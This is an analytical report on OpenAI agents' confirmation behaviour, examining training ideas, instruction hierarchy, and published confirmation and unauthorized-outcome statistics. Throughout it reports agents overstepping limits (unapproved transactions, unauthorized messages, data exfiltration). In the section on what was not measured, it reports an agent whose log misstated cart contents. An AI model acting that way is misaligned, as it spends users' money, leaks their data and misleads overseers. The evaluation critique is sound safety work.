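The decision boundary here is the line between clicks the agent should make on its own and clicks it should ask about first. OpenAI has not published its training data, labels or reward, so this section explains in general terms how such training can work.

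One method uses pairs of cases that differ only in whether the next click has consequences. For example, two checkout pages might show the same shoes, price and address, and the same "Continue" button. On the first page, the button opens a summary of the order. On the second, it places the order, according to a line of small print. The model should click the button on the first page but ask for approval on the second.

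If every example of asking came from a checkout page, the model could get them all right by asking at every checkout, including before harmless steps. In the pair, the model can't use the shop or the price to decide whether to ask, so it has to determine what the button does.

In supervised learning, the model would imitate the right response to each case. In reinforcement learning, it would choose for itself and receive a score. Suppose the scoring system deducts *c* points for a needless question and *L* points for acting without the required approval. If the model thinks there is a probability *p* that the next click needs approval, the average costs are:

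- Asking: (1 − *p*) × *c*
- Acting: *p* × *L*

Asking has the lower expected penalty when *p*, the estimated probability that a click needs approval, is greater than *c* / (*c* + *L*), where *c* is the penalty for a needless question and *L* is the penalty for an unapproved action. If *c* is 1 point and *L* is 4, the model should ask when *p* is above 20%. Raising *L* to 19 lowers the threshold to 5%. The heavier penalty would raise recall, but users would have to answer more needless questions.

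OpenAI has disclosed slightly more about how it trained a related skill. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company trained agents to undo their own changes after a long run while protecting "simulated user work", so the agents had to tell their own edits from the simulated user's. The score for preserving the user's work rose from 0.08 with GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, to 0.53 with GPT-5.4. The training may not explain the whole increase, because the two models differ in other ways too, and GPT-5.4 still often failed.

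### The change with GPT-5.4

Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained its models on "a single confirmation behavior policy enforced in the model". In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5.4 to follow two policies. OpenAI sets the first, a platform policy that covers high-risk actions. Developers who build products on the model can add the second in the developer message, a set of instructions they send with the user's request.

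OpenAI now supplies its confirmation policy in the system message, both in ChatGPT and in the API. Operator's system prompt also contained a written rule, but training the model to follow a policy that can change is new.

This requires a different kind of example, because when the policy is configurable rather than fixed, the right response to the same screen depends on the instructions. An agent about to message a colleague should ask first if the policy requires approval for every message, but send it without asking if the policy exempts messages within the company. Training could pair these two cases in the same way as the two checkout pages, though OpenAI has not said whether it did.

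OpenAI gave three reasons for the change:

- It can update the system-level policy quickly if it finds a problem.
- Developers can customize the policy for their own products.
- OpenAI could later let users customize it too, for example to make it stricter, but it did not launch this with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describe the same two-level training and repeat the first two reasons, but they no longer mention customization by users.

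Changing the policy is quicker than retraining the model, which is a strong advantage. If OpenAI discovered that agents were opening store credit accounts without asking, it could add a sentence to the policy. This works only if the model follows a sentence it never saw in training. A badly worded update could also affect many products at once.

Customization also has good uses. A company that tests its own online shop with fake payments doesn't need its agent to ask before every checkout, while a hospital might want its agent to ask before opening a patient's record.

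Built-in confirmations could be awkward for developers. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer complained about the preview version of OpenAI's computer-use model. The model's reasoning summary indicated that it was confirming an action with the user, but the only action it requested was a screenshot. The API had raised no safety check to acknowledge, and the developer could not find instructions for answering. Better documentation might have solved this without a configurable policy.

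Customization also lets a developer loosen the rules, perhaps to make a product feel faster. The product's users may never see the policy and may assume that the agent asks as often as ChatGPT does. GPT-5.4 matched GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's published confirmation test, but OpenAI did not report how either model behaved under a developer's looser policy.

OpenAI did the opposite with a related safeguard. Earlier models relied on extra instructions to avoid overwriting a user's changes, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without "extra cautious prompting". The flagship GPT-5.6 model scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, down from GPT-5.5's 0.88, and both models scored 0.44 for completing the task without overwriting anything. The different treatment makes sense because hardly anyone wants an agent to overwrite their work, whereas the need for approval varies by product.

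### When the instructions conflict

OpenAI ranks the instructions its models receive in what it calls the instruction hierarchy. Platform rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text on a web page or in an email doesn't count as permission.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on GPT-5.4. OpenAI has not published its full platform policy, so assume the policy requires approval before any payment. The company lets the agent choose free seats and pay fare differences of up to $200 without asking, but requires it to ask before entering passport details. A user who has missed a connection writes, "Get me on the next flight to Lisbon and don't bother me with questions."

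| Next action | Platform policy | Company policy | User | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a free window seat | No rule | Don't ask | Don't ask | The agent acts |
| Pay a $180 fare difference | Ask | Don't ask | Don't ask | The agent asks |
| Enter the passport number | No rule | Ask | Don't ask | The agent asks |

The agent must ask before paying the $180, even though both the company and the user would let it pay, because neither can override the platform policy. It must ask about the passport because the company outranks the user.

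If the company had copied OpenAI's advice to developers, which allows "narrow, specific consent" in advance, the user could have avoided the passport question. "Give the airline my passport number" would probably qualify, but "don't bother me with questions" is too vague.

A user can also ask for more caution. If this user had written "show me the seat first", the agent should have asked about the seat. The company allows the agent to choose a seat without asking but doesn't forbid it to ask, so the two instructions don't conflict. If the airline's page includes a claim that the passenger has already approved all charges, the agent should ignore that claim.

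There is some evidence that newer models follow this ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 99.99% in automated tests where users tried to override system or developer instructions. This makes it more likely that the agent would ask about the passport despite the user's impatience. The $180 payment is a conflict between the developer and the platform, so this result doesn't show how a model would handle it.

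### What developers can switch off

OpenAI's developer guides do not list the confirmations that developers cannot switch off. The guides' rules on when an agent should ask are only recommendations, and OpenAI describes its sample instructions as "meant to be adapted". In the June 2026 edition, OpenAI told developers to treat the confirmation policy "as part of your product design" and to keep their applications in line with its usage policy and business terms. Developers therefore can't tell from the guides whether the model would obey an instruction to complete purchases without asking.

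Making the rules stricter is easier. When a developer runs an agent on its own systems through the API, the model only requests a click, and the developer's software carries it out. That software can hold any click until the user approves it, even if the model didn't ask for approval.

The same software can also approve actions without involving a person. In a sample program from OpenAI, an agent creates a visitor badge for someone named Mira. Before the agent types or clicks, a short function checks the action and approves it only if it uses the right field or button and the name is Mira. This is harmless on a made-up page, and arguably safer than asking a bored user. But a developer could write a similar function that approves every purchase without asking the person whose money the agent spends.

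OpenAI recommends that Astra operate the browser by writing short programs instead of requesting individual clicks, which makes permission checks harder to place. One program can fill in a form and submit it without pausing for the user to object. Developers therefore need to build the checks into the functions the programs use. In one sample, the user must approve every program before it runs, but a user could miss an order placed in the last of 40 lines. OpenAI warns that this approval does not replace rules for particular actions.

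Developers may also weaken confirmations by accident. OpenAI notes in its prompting advice for Astra that the model is more likely to ask a question when the answer "could materially change the result", so it may stop when the user expects it to continue. Developers can adjust this with instructions. These questions are mostly about the user's preferences, such as an aisle or a window seat, rather than approval. However, a broad instruction to make reasonable assumptions and keep going might also reduce requests for approval, so a developer would need to test the confirmations again after adding it.

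### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Several gaps make it hard to judge the training from outside:

- **The examples.** OpenAI has not published the confirmation datasets or their size. It has also not said whether people or models wrote them, or how many cases taught the model when *not* to ask.
- **The labels and reward.** Outsiders don't know who decided the borderline cases, or how heavily OpenAI penalized a needless question compared with a missed one.
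- **The platform policy.** The GPT-5.4 card refers to "high-risk actions" without listing them. Two of the test categories are financial transactions and high-stakes communication, so the policy probably covers both, but the boundary is unclear.
- **Behavior under other policies.** OpenAI's confirmation results don't show how reliably the models follow a developer's stricter rule, or whether they resist one that is too loose.

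The missing platform policy also makes failures hard to diagnose. If an agent in another company's app pays a bill without asking, the user can't tell from the charge whether the model broke OpenAI's rule or correctly followed a developer's rule that OpenAI allows.

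## The tests published with Operator in January 2025

OpenAI published two tests of Operator that are relevant to confirmations. In the first, it counted the mistakes made by a version without safeguards. In the second, it measured how often the version with safeguards asked for approval before a risky action. OpenAI also claims in the system card that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The two tests are not enough to establish that figure, because it also depends on how often users catch a mistake when the agent asks them.

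### Thirteen errors in 100 tasks

For the first test, OpenAI gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected people to use Operator for, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that "caused some nuisance". OpenAI judged that eight of them were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible, or possibly severe:

- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
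- It wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, and did this twice.
- It put the wrong date on a reminder for the user to take their medication.
- It ordered the wrong item for food delivery.

These errors are serious for different reasons. The sender usually can't take back an email once the wrong person has read it. The emails that lost their labels still exist, but their owner may have to sort hundreds of them again by hand. The medication reminder is the easiest to correct if the user notices the wrong date, but a user who relies on it may miss a dose first. That is probably why OpenAI did not count this error as easy to correct.

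The test counted only harmful errors, so the share of tasks that Operator failed could have been well above 13%. For example, *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI's launch post for the model, reports that a search for a townhouse in Seattle succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. A bad list of houses wastes the user's time, but it doesn't send or buy anything. The card also gives the number of errors, not the number of tasks with errors, so two of the 13 may have come from the same prompt.

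The day after the launch, Keegan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer* that Operator had made "a consequential mistake 13% of the time". That figure includes the eight errors that were easy to reverse, as Keegan partly acknowledges later in the article. The rate for the more serious errors was 5%.

Even 5% is a rough estimate. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of real tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 11%, meaning that true rates in this range are reasonably compatible with the result. For all 13 errors, the interval would be about 8% to 21%. These intervals use the Wilson method, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, is less reliable at this size. In the paper's simulations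 with 100 test questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

OpenAI gave no interval for either count. This is common in the field. Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. OpenAI chose the prompts before Operator had any public users, so it had to guess what users would ask for. The real rate of harmful errors would be lower than in the test if users mostly asked Operator to look things up, and could be higher if they mostly asked it to manage their inboxes.

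The wording of a prompt also affects how often the model succeeds. In the launch post, OpenAI compared two versions of a request for a concert hall in London. The model succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and told it to check the site's filters, but in 3 of 10 when the prompt left these out. The card doesn't say who wrote the 100 prompts, and people who know the model well may write clearer prompts than its customers do.

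### The 607-task test

OpenAI ran the second test on the version with safeguards, using 607 tasks across the 20 categories of risky action in its policy. OpenAI reports an average recall of 92%, meaning that the model asked for confirmation, on average, in 92% of the cases that required it. If each task contained one action that needed approval, the model went ahead without asking in about 49 of them.

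The card describes recall as "the fraction of the time a confirmation is needed", which literally means how often the agent should ask. This is probably a wording mistake, since OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent uses the term in its usual sense.

"Average" is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have divided the number of confirmations by 607, or it may have scored each of the 20 categories and averaged the scores. The results differ if some categories contain many more tasks than others. Under the first method, the 95% interval would be about 90% to 94%, so chance matters much less here than in the 100-prompt test.

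A bigger problem is that an average can hide a weak category. Suppose all 20 categories were the same size. If the model always asked for approval in 18 of them but only 20% of the time in the other two, its average would still be 92%. If one of the weak categories was sending messages, and messages made up half of the actions that needed a particular user's approval, recall for that user would be about 60%.

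OpenAI published no category scores for this model, so outsiders can't tell whether the misses were spread evenly or concentrated in a category such as payments. Bowyer and colleagues argue that researchers should treat each sub-task of a benchmark separately instead of relying on the size of the whole set, and the Operator test averaged only about 30 tasks per category. If the model asked in 27 of 30 cases, the interval for that category would be roughly 74% to 97%. Category scores would therefore have been imprecise, but they would still have revealed a category in which the model asked only 20% of the time.

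The card also leaves out how OpenAI graded the answers and whether the test tasks resembled the training examples. If they were very similar, the model might do worse on an unfamiliar website. However, Operator's 92% may also be an underestimate. OpenAI reran the test on later models and noted beside ChatGPT agent's score that limitations of the evaluation made that figure too low, though it did not say this about Operator's score in January.

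### Did confirmations cut the risk by 90%?

Directly after the list of errors, OpenAI writes that confirmations "reduced the risk by approximately 90%". The card does not show the calculation or define "the risk".

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI rounded the 92% recall, which would mean it counted every error as harmless once the agent had asked about it.

OpenAI may instead have repeated the 100 prompts with the safeguards on. Then the 90% can't refer to the five serious errors alone, because leaving one would be an 80% reduction and leaving none would be 100%. Going from all 13 errors to one would be a 92% reduction, which is consistent with the reported figure. But the card reports no such rerun, and someone would still have had to decide which errors a user would have stopped. OpenAI could also have weighted the errors by severity, and then outsiders couldn't reconstruct the figure.

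Confirmations don't stop the agent from making errors, so how much they help depends on the user. Keegan, however, took the claim to mean that OpenAI had reduced the error rate itself by about 90%.

A simple model shows how much. It is this report's own, not OpenAI's. Start with the five serious errors per 100 tasks, and assume that the agent asks for approval before 92% of them. Let *c* be the chance that a user who is asked notices the error and stops it. The number of serious errors that still get through is then:

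5 × (1 − 0.92 × *c*)

| Chance that the user notices (*c*) | Serious errors left per 100 tasks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 83% |
| 75% | 1.6 | 69% |
| 50% | 2.7 | 46% |
| 25% | 3.9 | 23% |

To reach a 90% reduction in this model, users would have to notice about 98% of the errors they are asked about (0.90 / 0.92), which seems very optimistic. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a similar agent, found that its 12 participants correctly judged only 39% to 65% of wrong results, depending on the display. They were checking finished answers, not approving a purchase, so these figures aren't estimates of *c*, but they are a reason to doubt that users would notice 98% of errors.

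The starting figure of five is also uncertain. If the true rate of serious errors is between 2% and 11% and *c* is 50%, about one to six serious errors per 100 tasks would get through.

The model also makes several assumptions that could be wrong:

- **The agent was supposed to ask about all five errors.** The rule in the extracted system prompt, which Willison quoted, covers messages, purchases and edits to data, so it clearly applies to the email and the food order and probably to the labels. The medication reminder is less clear, since it is a private note that the agent might not count as an appointment or an edit. If the agent never asked about reminders, 1.3 serious errors per 100 tasks would remain even with a perfectly attentive user.
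- **The agent is as likely to ask when it is making a mistake as when it isn't.** This is reasonable for the email, because the agent knows it is sending something even if the address is wrong. It is less reasonable for the labels. An agent that removes labels because it misunderstands a button may not realise that it is changing anything, so it has no reason to ask.
- **The other safeguards catch nothing.** This makes the model too pessimistic. Three of the five errors involved email, where watch mode was supposed to keep the user at the screen, and an attentive user might have stopped one of them without being asked.
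- **The version with safeguards makes the same errors as the version without.** Any further training between the two tests could have changed how often the model made mistakes.

Some of the assumptions overstate the reduction and others understate it, so the table can't show what the true reduction was. It does show that the 92% recall alone is not enough to support the claim. OpenAI is more cautious where it reports the recall figure, writing only that it believes asking this often "significantly reduces the risk of harm". This is plausible even if users miss half of the errors.

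OpenAI could have tested the stronger claim directly by giving real people the same tasks with confirmations on and off, then counting the harmful errors that still occurred. One hundred tasks would be too few, because even if confirmations cut serious errors from 5% to 0.5%, a run of 100 tasks with confirmations on would have no serious errors about 61% of the time and could be mistaken for a perfect result. With 1,000 tasks in each group, the difference would be clear, with about 50 serious errors expected with confirmations off and 5 with them on.

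### Several actions in a row

A recall of 92% sounds high for one action, but people who use an agent regularly will have it take many. If the agent asks before each consequential action with a probability of 92%, and the actions are independent, the chance that it asks before all of them falls quickly:

- Two actions: 85%
- Five actions: 66%
- Ten actions: 43%

So a user who asks the agent to book flights, a hotel, a car and several restaurants for a trip can't be sure it will ask for approval before each booking. Over ten such actions, the agent would skip an average of 0.8 confirmations.

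The actions probably aren't independent. Suppose a user asks the agent to email ten clients from the same account. If the agent recognises the "Send" button the first time, it will probably recognise it the other nine times, and if it doesn't, it may miss it every time. In the most extreme case, it would ask before all ten emails 92% of the time and before none of them 8% of the time. The average number of skipped confirmations per task would still be 0.8, but they would all occur in 8% of the tasks.

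A skipped confirmation does no harm if the action was correct, and most actions probably were. By OpenAI's figures, about 5 tasks in 100 led to a serious error, and the agent would fail to ask for confirmation in about 8% of those. That gives 0.4 unapproved serious errors per 100 tasks, as in the first row of the table. The 43% is the chance that the user gets to review every action in a series of ten, and the chance that all ten turn out fine is higher.

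### What OpenAI did not measure

Without a precision figure, outsiders can't tell whether Operator asked for approval more often than users would tolerate, though the 92% recall suggests that it didn't stop at every step. OpenAI did check refusals and the prompt-injection monitor for excessive caution.

The recall figure measures whether Operator asked for approval, but not whether it described the action correctly. In the system card's example of deleting emails, Operator's question names the Gmail label, so the user could notice if the label was wrong. But if Operator had also selected an email from the user's landlord by mistake, the question would have been misleading, and the user could have discovered the mistake only by looking at the screenshot.

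When the agent asks for approval, its description of the action may be wrong for the same reason as the action itself. Operator often misread long strings, and if it misreads an email address, it can type the wrong address and then repeat it in the question. The user would at least see that error. It is worse if the agent types one address and reports another. In research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a Microsoft agent made a similar error. Its log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

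OpenAI published no test of whether people checked the agent's work before approving it. *c* could be close to 100% for someone ordering a single pizza and much lower for someone approving their twentieth email of the day.

OpenAI published no figure for how many tasks Operator could finish while also asking for confirmation at the right moments. In the launch post, it reports that Operator's model, CUA, completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for using a whole computer. In a sample prompt from that benchmark, the user says they won't be watching and adds "please don't ask for confirmation". This makes sense for an automated test, since nobody is there to answer. OpenAI therefore measured the model's ability to finish tasks at least partly under instructions not to ask, and it measured confirmations separately.

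OpenAI looked at missed confirmations again when it released the model to developers in March 2025. In an 11 March addition to the system card, OpenAI describes a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The testers looked for "the model missing confirmations for sensitive tasks", among other things. They found that confirmations and the other safeguards helped, but that mistakes were still possible. OpenAI recommended that developers oversee the model carefully. It did not report how many confirmations the model had missed.

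## Confirmation rates in later system cards, 2025–2026

After January 2025, OpenAI published confirmation rates for nine more models. The overall rate stayed between 91% and 94%, while the rate for payments and other serious actions was between 98% and 100%. OpenAI replaced the test in March 2026, so rates from before and after the change are not directly comparable. It did not publish the number of trials behind any of these rates.

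### The published rates

The last column of the table gives the rate for all kinds of action in 2025, and the score OpenAI labels "general confirmation" in 2026. A dash means OpenAI gave no figure.

| Card | Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Sharing permissions | Overall or general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original test** | | | | | |
| January 2025 | Operator 4o | – | – | – | 92% |
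| May 2025 | Operator o3 | 100% | – | – | 94% |
| July 2025 | Operator 4o | – | – | – | 90.8% |
| July 2025 | Operator o3 | – | – | – | 92.1% |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 91.0% |
| **New test** | | | | | |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | – | 94% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | – | 91% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | – | 94% |
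| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | – | 94% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | – | 93% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | – | 94% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | – | 93% |

OpenAI described the May 2025 run as the same evaluation it had used in January, when the test had 607 tasks. In July, OpenAI reported results for ChatGPT agent and both versions of Operator, with separate figures for critical actions. The 2026 rows come from what OpenAI called a "new improved version" of the test, which it introduced with GPT-5.4 and also ran on two earlier models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI added GPT-5.5 in April and the three GPT-5.6 models in July: Sol (the flagship), Terra (a cheaper model) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest).

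The three July 2025 rows are the safest to compare because OpenAI published them side by side for the same measure. The 2026 rows also share a test, but it is a different version from the 2025 one. The table therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5, at 94%, asks more reliably than ChatGPT agent did at 91.0%. OpenAI did not explain what it had improved in the test, and none of these cards gives one model's score on both versions. Such a score would have shown how much of the gap came from the test.

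Even within the 2026 rows, some scores are probably months older than others. The confirmation scores for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are identical in the March, April and July cards, although OpenAI warns that values for older models may vary because it tests recent versions of them. Scores on other tests did vary. For example, GPT-5.5's score for handling requests about violent crime fell from 0.979 in April to 0.940 in July. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI copied the old confirmation scores into each new card.

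The cards also leave out how much reasoning the models did before each action. OpenAI presents many GPT-5.6 results as curves across levels of reasoning effort, but gives only one confirmation score per model, without stating the level. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, because they account for most use. If the July confirmation scores came from a higher setting, they may not reflect how the models behaved for most users.

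### Why Operator's figures fell between May and July

Both versions of Operator had lower confirmation rates in July 2025 than in OpenAI's earlier reports. The 4o version fell from 92% to 90.8%, and the o3 version from 94% to 92.1%. Rounding can't explain all of the drop, because the earlier figures must have been at least 91.5% and 93.5% before rounding.

OpenAI gave no reason for the drop. The 92% that it quoted for the 4o version in May was probably the January result, not a new run. In a footnote about a different test, OpenAI said its infrastructure had changed so much since the 4o launch that it could no longer run some new evaluations on that model. The July figure of 90.8% may therefore come from a revised setup, or from grading old runs again with a new grader. Either would explain why the rates for both versions fell.

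Chance alone could also explain the difference. With 607 tasks and a rate of 92%, the standard error of a single run is about 1.1 percentage points, so two independent runs of an unchanged model could easily differ by one or two points.

The same applies to the improvement that OpenAI reported in May. On 607 tasks, a rise from 92% to 94% means about 12 more confirmations. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

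√(0.94 × 0.06 / 607 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 607) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the improvement then runs from about −1 to +5 points, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

But if both models faced the same tasks, the runs weren't fully independent, and a task-by-task comparison could be more informative. If the o3 version asked on 20 tasks where the 4o version hadn't, and failed to ask on 8 where the 4o version had, the net gain would be 12, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If the counts were 40 and 28, the net gain would still be 12, but chance could easily produce that split. OpenAI has the task-level results needed to settle this but published only the averages.

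The o3 version was ahead again in July, by 1.3 points, which makes a small real improvement somewhat more likely unless OpenAI had only regraded the same runs. ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is 1.1 points below Operator o3's score, a gap that chance could also easily explain. There is no good evidence that the newer product was worse at asking for confirmation, but it was clearly worse at refusing high-stakes financial tasks.

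### How far 91% understates the true rate

OpenAI noted beside ChatGPT agent's score that the figure was too low because "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives". These are cases that the test recorded as failures although the agent had behaved correctly. OpenAI gave no examples. The agent may have asked for approval two steps before the purchase, while the grader looked for a question immediately before it. Or a website may have failed to load, so that the agent never reached the step that needed approval.

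The size of the correction depends on what "a large fraction" means. The test recorded failures in 9% of cases:

- If half of them were false, the true rate would be 95.5%.
- If three quarters were false, it would be about 98%.

These corrections only raise the rate. A grader can also record a success when the agent asked about the wrong thing or asked after acting. If 2% of the recorded successes were wrong in this way, the true rate would fall by 1.8 points, from 95.5% to 93.7%. OpenAI reported what it found among the failures and did not mention checking the successes.

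The note also complicates the comparison with Operator, because OpenAI attached it only to ChatGPT agent's score. If the grader made the same mistakes with all three models, their ranking would probably still be correct. But ChatGPT agent had more tools than Operator and may have asked at different points in a task. If that led the grader to miss more of its questions, the agent could have been better at asking than either version of Operator, even though it scored lower than Operator o3.

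### What a score of 100% can show

ChatGPT agent's results look much better for critical actions than overall. It asked for approval before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to sharing permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. These results matter more than the average because failing to ask in these cases could do the most damage.

If the overall test included the critical cases, almost all of the agent's missed confirmations were for non-critical actions. If critical actions made up 15% of the cases, for example, the confirmation rate for the rest would be (91 − 15) / 0.85, or about 89%. If they made up 40%, it would be 85%. OpenAI did not report what share of the cases were critical.

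A perfect score also needs a trial count. If an agent really skips the question with probability *p*, the chance that it skips none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

- 30 trials: about 10%
- 300 trials: about 1%
- 3,000 trials: about 0.1%

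OpenAI reported in May 2025 that Operator o3 "now confirms in 100% of the financial transactions in our eval set". The word "now" suggests that the 4o version had missed some. If financial transactions were an average-sized category in the original test, there were about 30. Confirming all 30 would not rule out a miss rate of 5%.

The July figures suggest a larger test than January's. A score of 99.9% requires at least one miss, and one miss rounds to 99.9% only with at least 667 trials, more than the 607 tasks in the entire January set. The overall figure of 91.0% doesn't fit a single run of 607 tasks either, because 552 confirmations would give 90.9% and 553 would give 91.1%. OpenAI may have run each task several times, used more tasks, or averaged the scores of separate categories.

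If the financial test also had 667 trials, a perfect result would put the miss rate below about 0.5%. That would be strong evidence that the agent rarely misses the kinds of transaction in the test. But repeating a task is less informative than adding a new one, because an agent that recognises the "Pay now" button on one page 20 times may still miss an unlabelled icon on another.

The new test's scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI rounds them to two decimal places. A score of 1.00 could mean any rate from 99.5% up, which would allow up to one unapproved payment in every 200.

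In the July 2026 results for payments, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 1.00, but Sol and Terra scored 0.98, or one missed confirmation request in every 50 payments. With 100 trials per model, the drop could be just two misses, which would tell us very little. With 1,000, Sol and Terra would each have about 20 misses, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would each have no more than five, and that difference would be hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI doesn't comment on these scores, although elsewhere in the same card it says which declines are statistically significant.

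### The manual checks on private data

Neither version of the test has a published score for sharing personal information. OpenAI checked this separately in 2025, by hand and on a very small scale.

In May, OpenAI reviewed nine scenarios for leaks of private data by Operator o3 and concluded that there was "a low level of residual risk". It did not report how many scenarios went well. It also claimed that confirmations removed most of the risk that the model would inadvertently give away data it could access.

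In July, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of leaking data, and the agent passed all eight. An agent that leaked data in one of every ten such tasks would still pass all eight 43% of the time (0.9⁸). The result therefore shows little more than that the agent leaks data in fewer than half of such tasks.

OpenAI describes a pass as the agent not sharing the data "mistakenly and without user confirmation". Read literally, that description would let an agent pass by asking whether to send a medical history to the wrong clinic, even if the user approved. OpenAI did not describe the eight tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether any involved a page that collects text as the agent types it.

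### Why the general rate stays in the low nineties

The general score has hardly changed in the new test. Six of the seven models scored 93% or 94%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 91%. If the new test still had 607 tasks, even the gap between 91% and 94% would barely reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, before correcting for comparing the highest and lowest of seven scores.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.94 for general confirmations. On a test of whether a model could completely undo its own changes after a long task, the score rose from 0.18 with GPT-5.4 to 0.52 with GPT-5.5.

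One explanation is that the models still fail to recognise some actions that need approval. An unlabelled icon or a form that saves automatically may remain difficult even for a model that has improved at other work. OpenAI may also have accepted this rate to limit needless questions, but outsiders can't tell without precision figures.

Grading errors may also cap the scores. If the grader wrongly marks 6% of the cases as failures, every perfect model will score 94%. OpenAI acknowledged a problem of this kind in the old test but did not say whether the new version fixed it.

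Or the remaining cases may be ambiguous. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an agent should ask before accepting a meeting invitation or renaming a shared file. If OpenAI's graders accepted only one answer in such cases, a model could lose points without making an obvious mistake.

The pattern of scores fits a faulty grader or ambiguous cases better than a general inability to ask for approval. Several quite different models plateau at almost the same score, and they do much better on payments and high-stakes messages, where both the need for approval and the correct answer are usually clear. This evidence is only circumstantial, and a list of the failed cases would help more. If every model failed the same cases, the grader or the labels would be the likely cause, though a shared weakness in the models could produce a similar pattern. OpenAI could then have people label those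 cases independently and see how often they agreed.

### GPT-6 and the move to measuring outcomes

OpenAI changed its approach again with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, counting how often an agent's work ended in harm that the user had not authorized. The model safety section of the Astra card has no table of confirmation rates like the one in the GPT-5.6 card, and neither does the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

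The agents worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications. OpenAI made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. It ran the models with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default. Each cell in the table gives the rate without the policy, then the rate with it.

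| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 19.7% → 7.2% | 13.5% → 5.7% | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 33.5% → 5.3% | 24.6% → 4.6% | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external message | 15.6% → 7.3% | 10.6% → 6.6% | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4% → 8.5% | 9.6% → 4.6% | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |

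For the GPT-5.6 models, the policy cut unauthorized transactions by more than 80%. This is better evidence than any of the recall figures that written confirmation rules matter, because OpenAI compared the same model with and without the rules. Astra improved less, probably because it made far fewer unauthorized transactions to begin with.

The policy did not reduce data exfiltration by Astra, meaning the transfer of private data to places it should not go. The rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is too small a change to suggest that the policy did harm. Asking for approval at the last step is also least suited to preventing this kind of damage.

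The table also shows that a high confirmation rate can be a poor guide to behavior on harder tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98% of financial transactions in the July test, but in the second test, which OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, it made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of cases even with the policy. The tests also rank the models differently. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna had the best score for payment confirmations, while Terra made the fewest unauthorized transactions.

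OpenAI did not report how the policy prevented harm. The agent may have asked for approval, chosen a safer route or given up on the task. If the test counted a task as safe whenever the agent stopped to ask, it included cases where a hurried person would have approved the request without reading it. As with the confirmation rates, OpenAI did not report how many trials it ran or how often the agent asked needlessly.

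OpenAI did publish counts for a test of dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra, so readers can calculate the uncertainty in the results. In each of 49 episodes, something changed while the agent was working, such as the user withdrawing permission. The agent behaved correctly in 45, or 92% (95% interval about 81% to 97%). It passed all 17 episodes in which a permission changed explicitly, but its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as about 16%.

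The first table in this section ends with GPT-5.6. By late November 2026, OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, listed several newer documents, including an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The index contains no scores, but any confirmation rates in those documents would extend the table.

### Tests by outside bodies

The system cards include neither the tasks nor the grading rules for OpenAI's confirmation test, so an outside group can't repeat it without OpenAI's help. The group would otherwise have to build a similar test.

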